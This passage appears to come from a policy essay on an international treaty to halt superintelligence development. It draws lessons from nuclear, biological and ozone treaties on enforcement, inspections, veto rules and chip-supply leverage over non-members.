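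After the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further damage to nuclear sites in that war. More than 100 international law experts called the new attack a clear violation of the UN Charter in a letter that Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) introduces.

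The bombing deprived Iran of plants it had spent years building, but the outside world now knows much less about its uranium than before. Under a 2015 agreement, by contrast, Iran had cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and accepted close inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement didn't last, because the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits.

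Data centres are easier to bomb than enrichment plants under a mountain, and a country that can't buy or make more chips would struggle to replace one. But bombs don't destroy the methods its engineers have learned, or copies of a finished model stored elsewhere, so an attack would have to come before training ended. After an attack, the country would probably expel any inspectors and hide its next cluster, which would make it much harder to assure other countries that the halt was holding.

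### Countries that stayed out and countries that cheated

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, nearly all of which have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their nuclear plants to stop them. North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which failed to end its programme. American officials had considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul.

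Governments have usually tolerated new nuclear powers, even though everybody knew what the weapons could do. A threat to bomb data centres over AI, whose dangers are more disputed, would be harder to believe, especially against a country that already had nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. A halt on superintelligence would have to do better, because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas the world has survived four countries acquiring the bomb outside the treaty. Suppose twenty governments or companies could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so secretly in any given year. Over thirty years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about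 45%.

The Biological Weapons Convention did worse against secret violations. Its members have promised since 1975 not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

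Western governments learned how large the programme was when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Members later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats.

A treaty limited to large training runs should do better because such runs are hard to hide, but research into training methods would be at least as easy to conceal as the Soviet programme was. Pasechnik's defection is a good argument for the asylum that Article X offers, since satellites could not have revealed what he knew.

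Under the draft treaty, members could also demand to inspect a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries could still rely on spies, satellites and inspectors at declared sites, but the drafters should remove this veto. Even without the veto, governments might hesitate to demand inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand similar ones, but none did in its first 25 years.

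### Binding rules without bombs

Several international lawyers want binding rules for AI that rely on other means. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), published four days after Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog proposes an institution modelled on the IAEA.

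The red lines appeal of 2025 also described gradual steps towards a treaty. Governments would define the limits, scientists would develop verifiable standards, and international forums would endorse them before negotiations began (Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*). LawAI, a research institute, thinks a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a serious security incident might persuade states to accept binding law. Both have arguably happened in 2026, but the United States and China have not agreed to a treaty.

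Rules can be binding even if nobody goes to war over them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members stopped trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. They also set up a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But the substitutes were cheap and worked well, so a country lost little by giving up the old chemicals.

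An AI treaty could offer a similar bargain, because few countries can make advanced chips on their own. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of those chips. Under the draft treaty, members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders could buy neither the chips nor the machines. Most governments would probably find it cheaper to join than to build their own chip industry, so the coalition would rarely need to consider using force against them.

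This pressure would work much less well on China, which makes some of its own AI chips, or on the United States, which designs most of the world's. No coalition could safely bomb either country. A worldwide halt would therefore require both governments' support and inspections good enough for each to trust the other.
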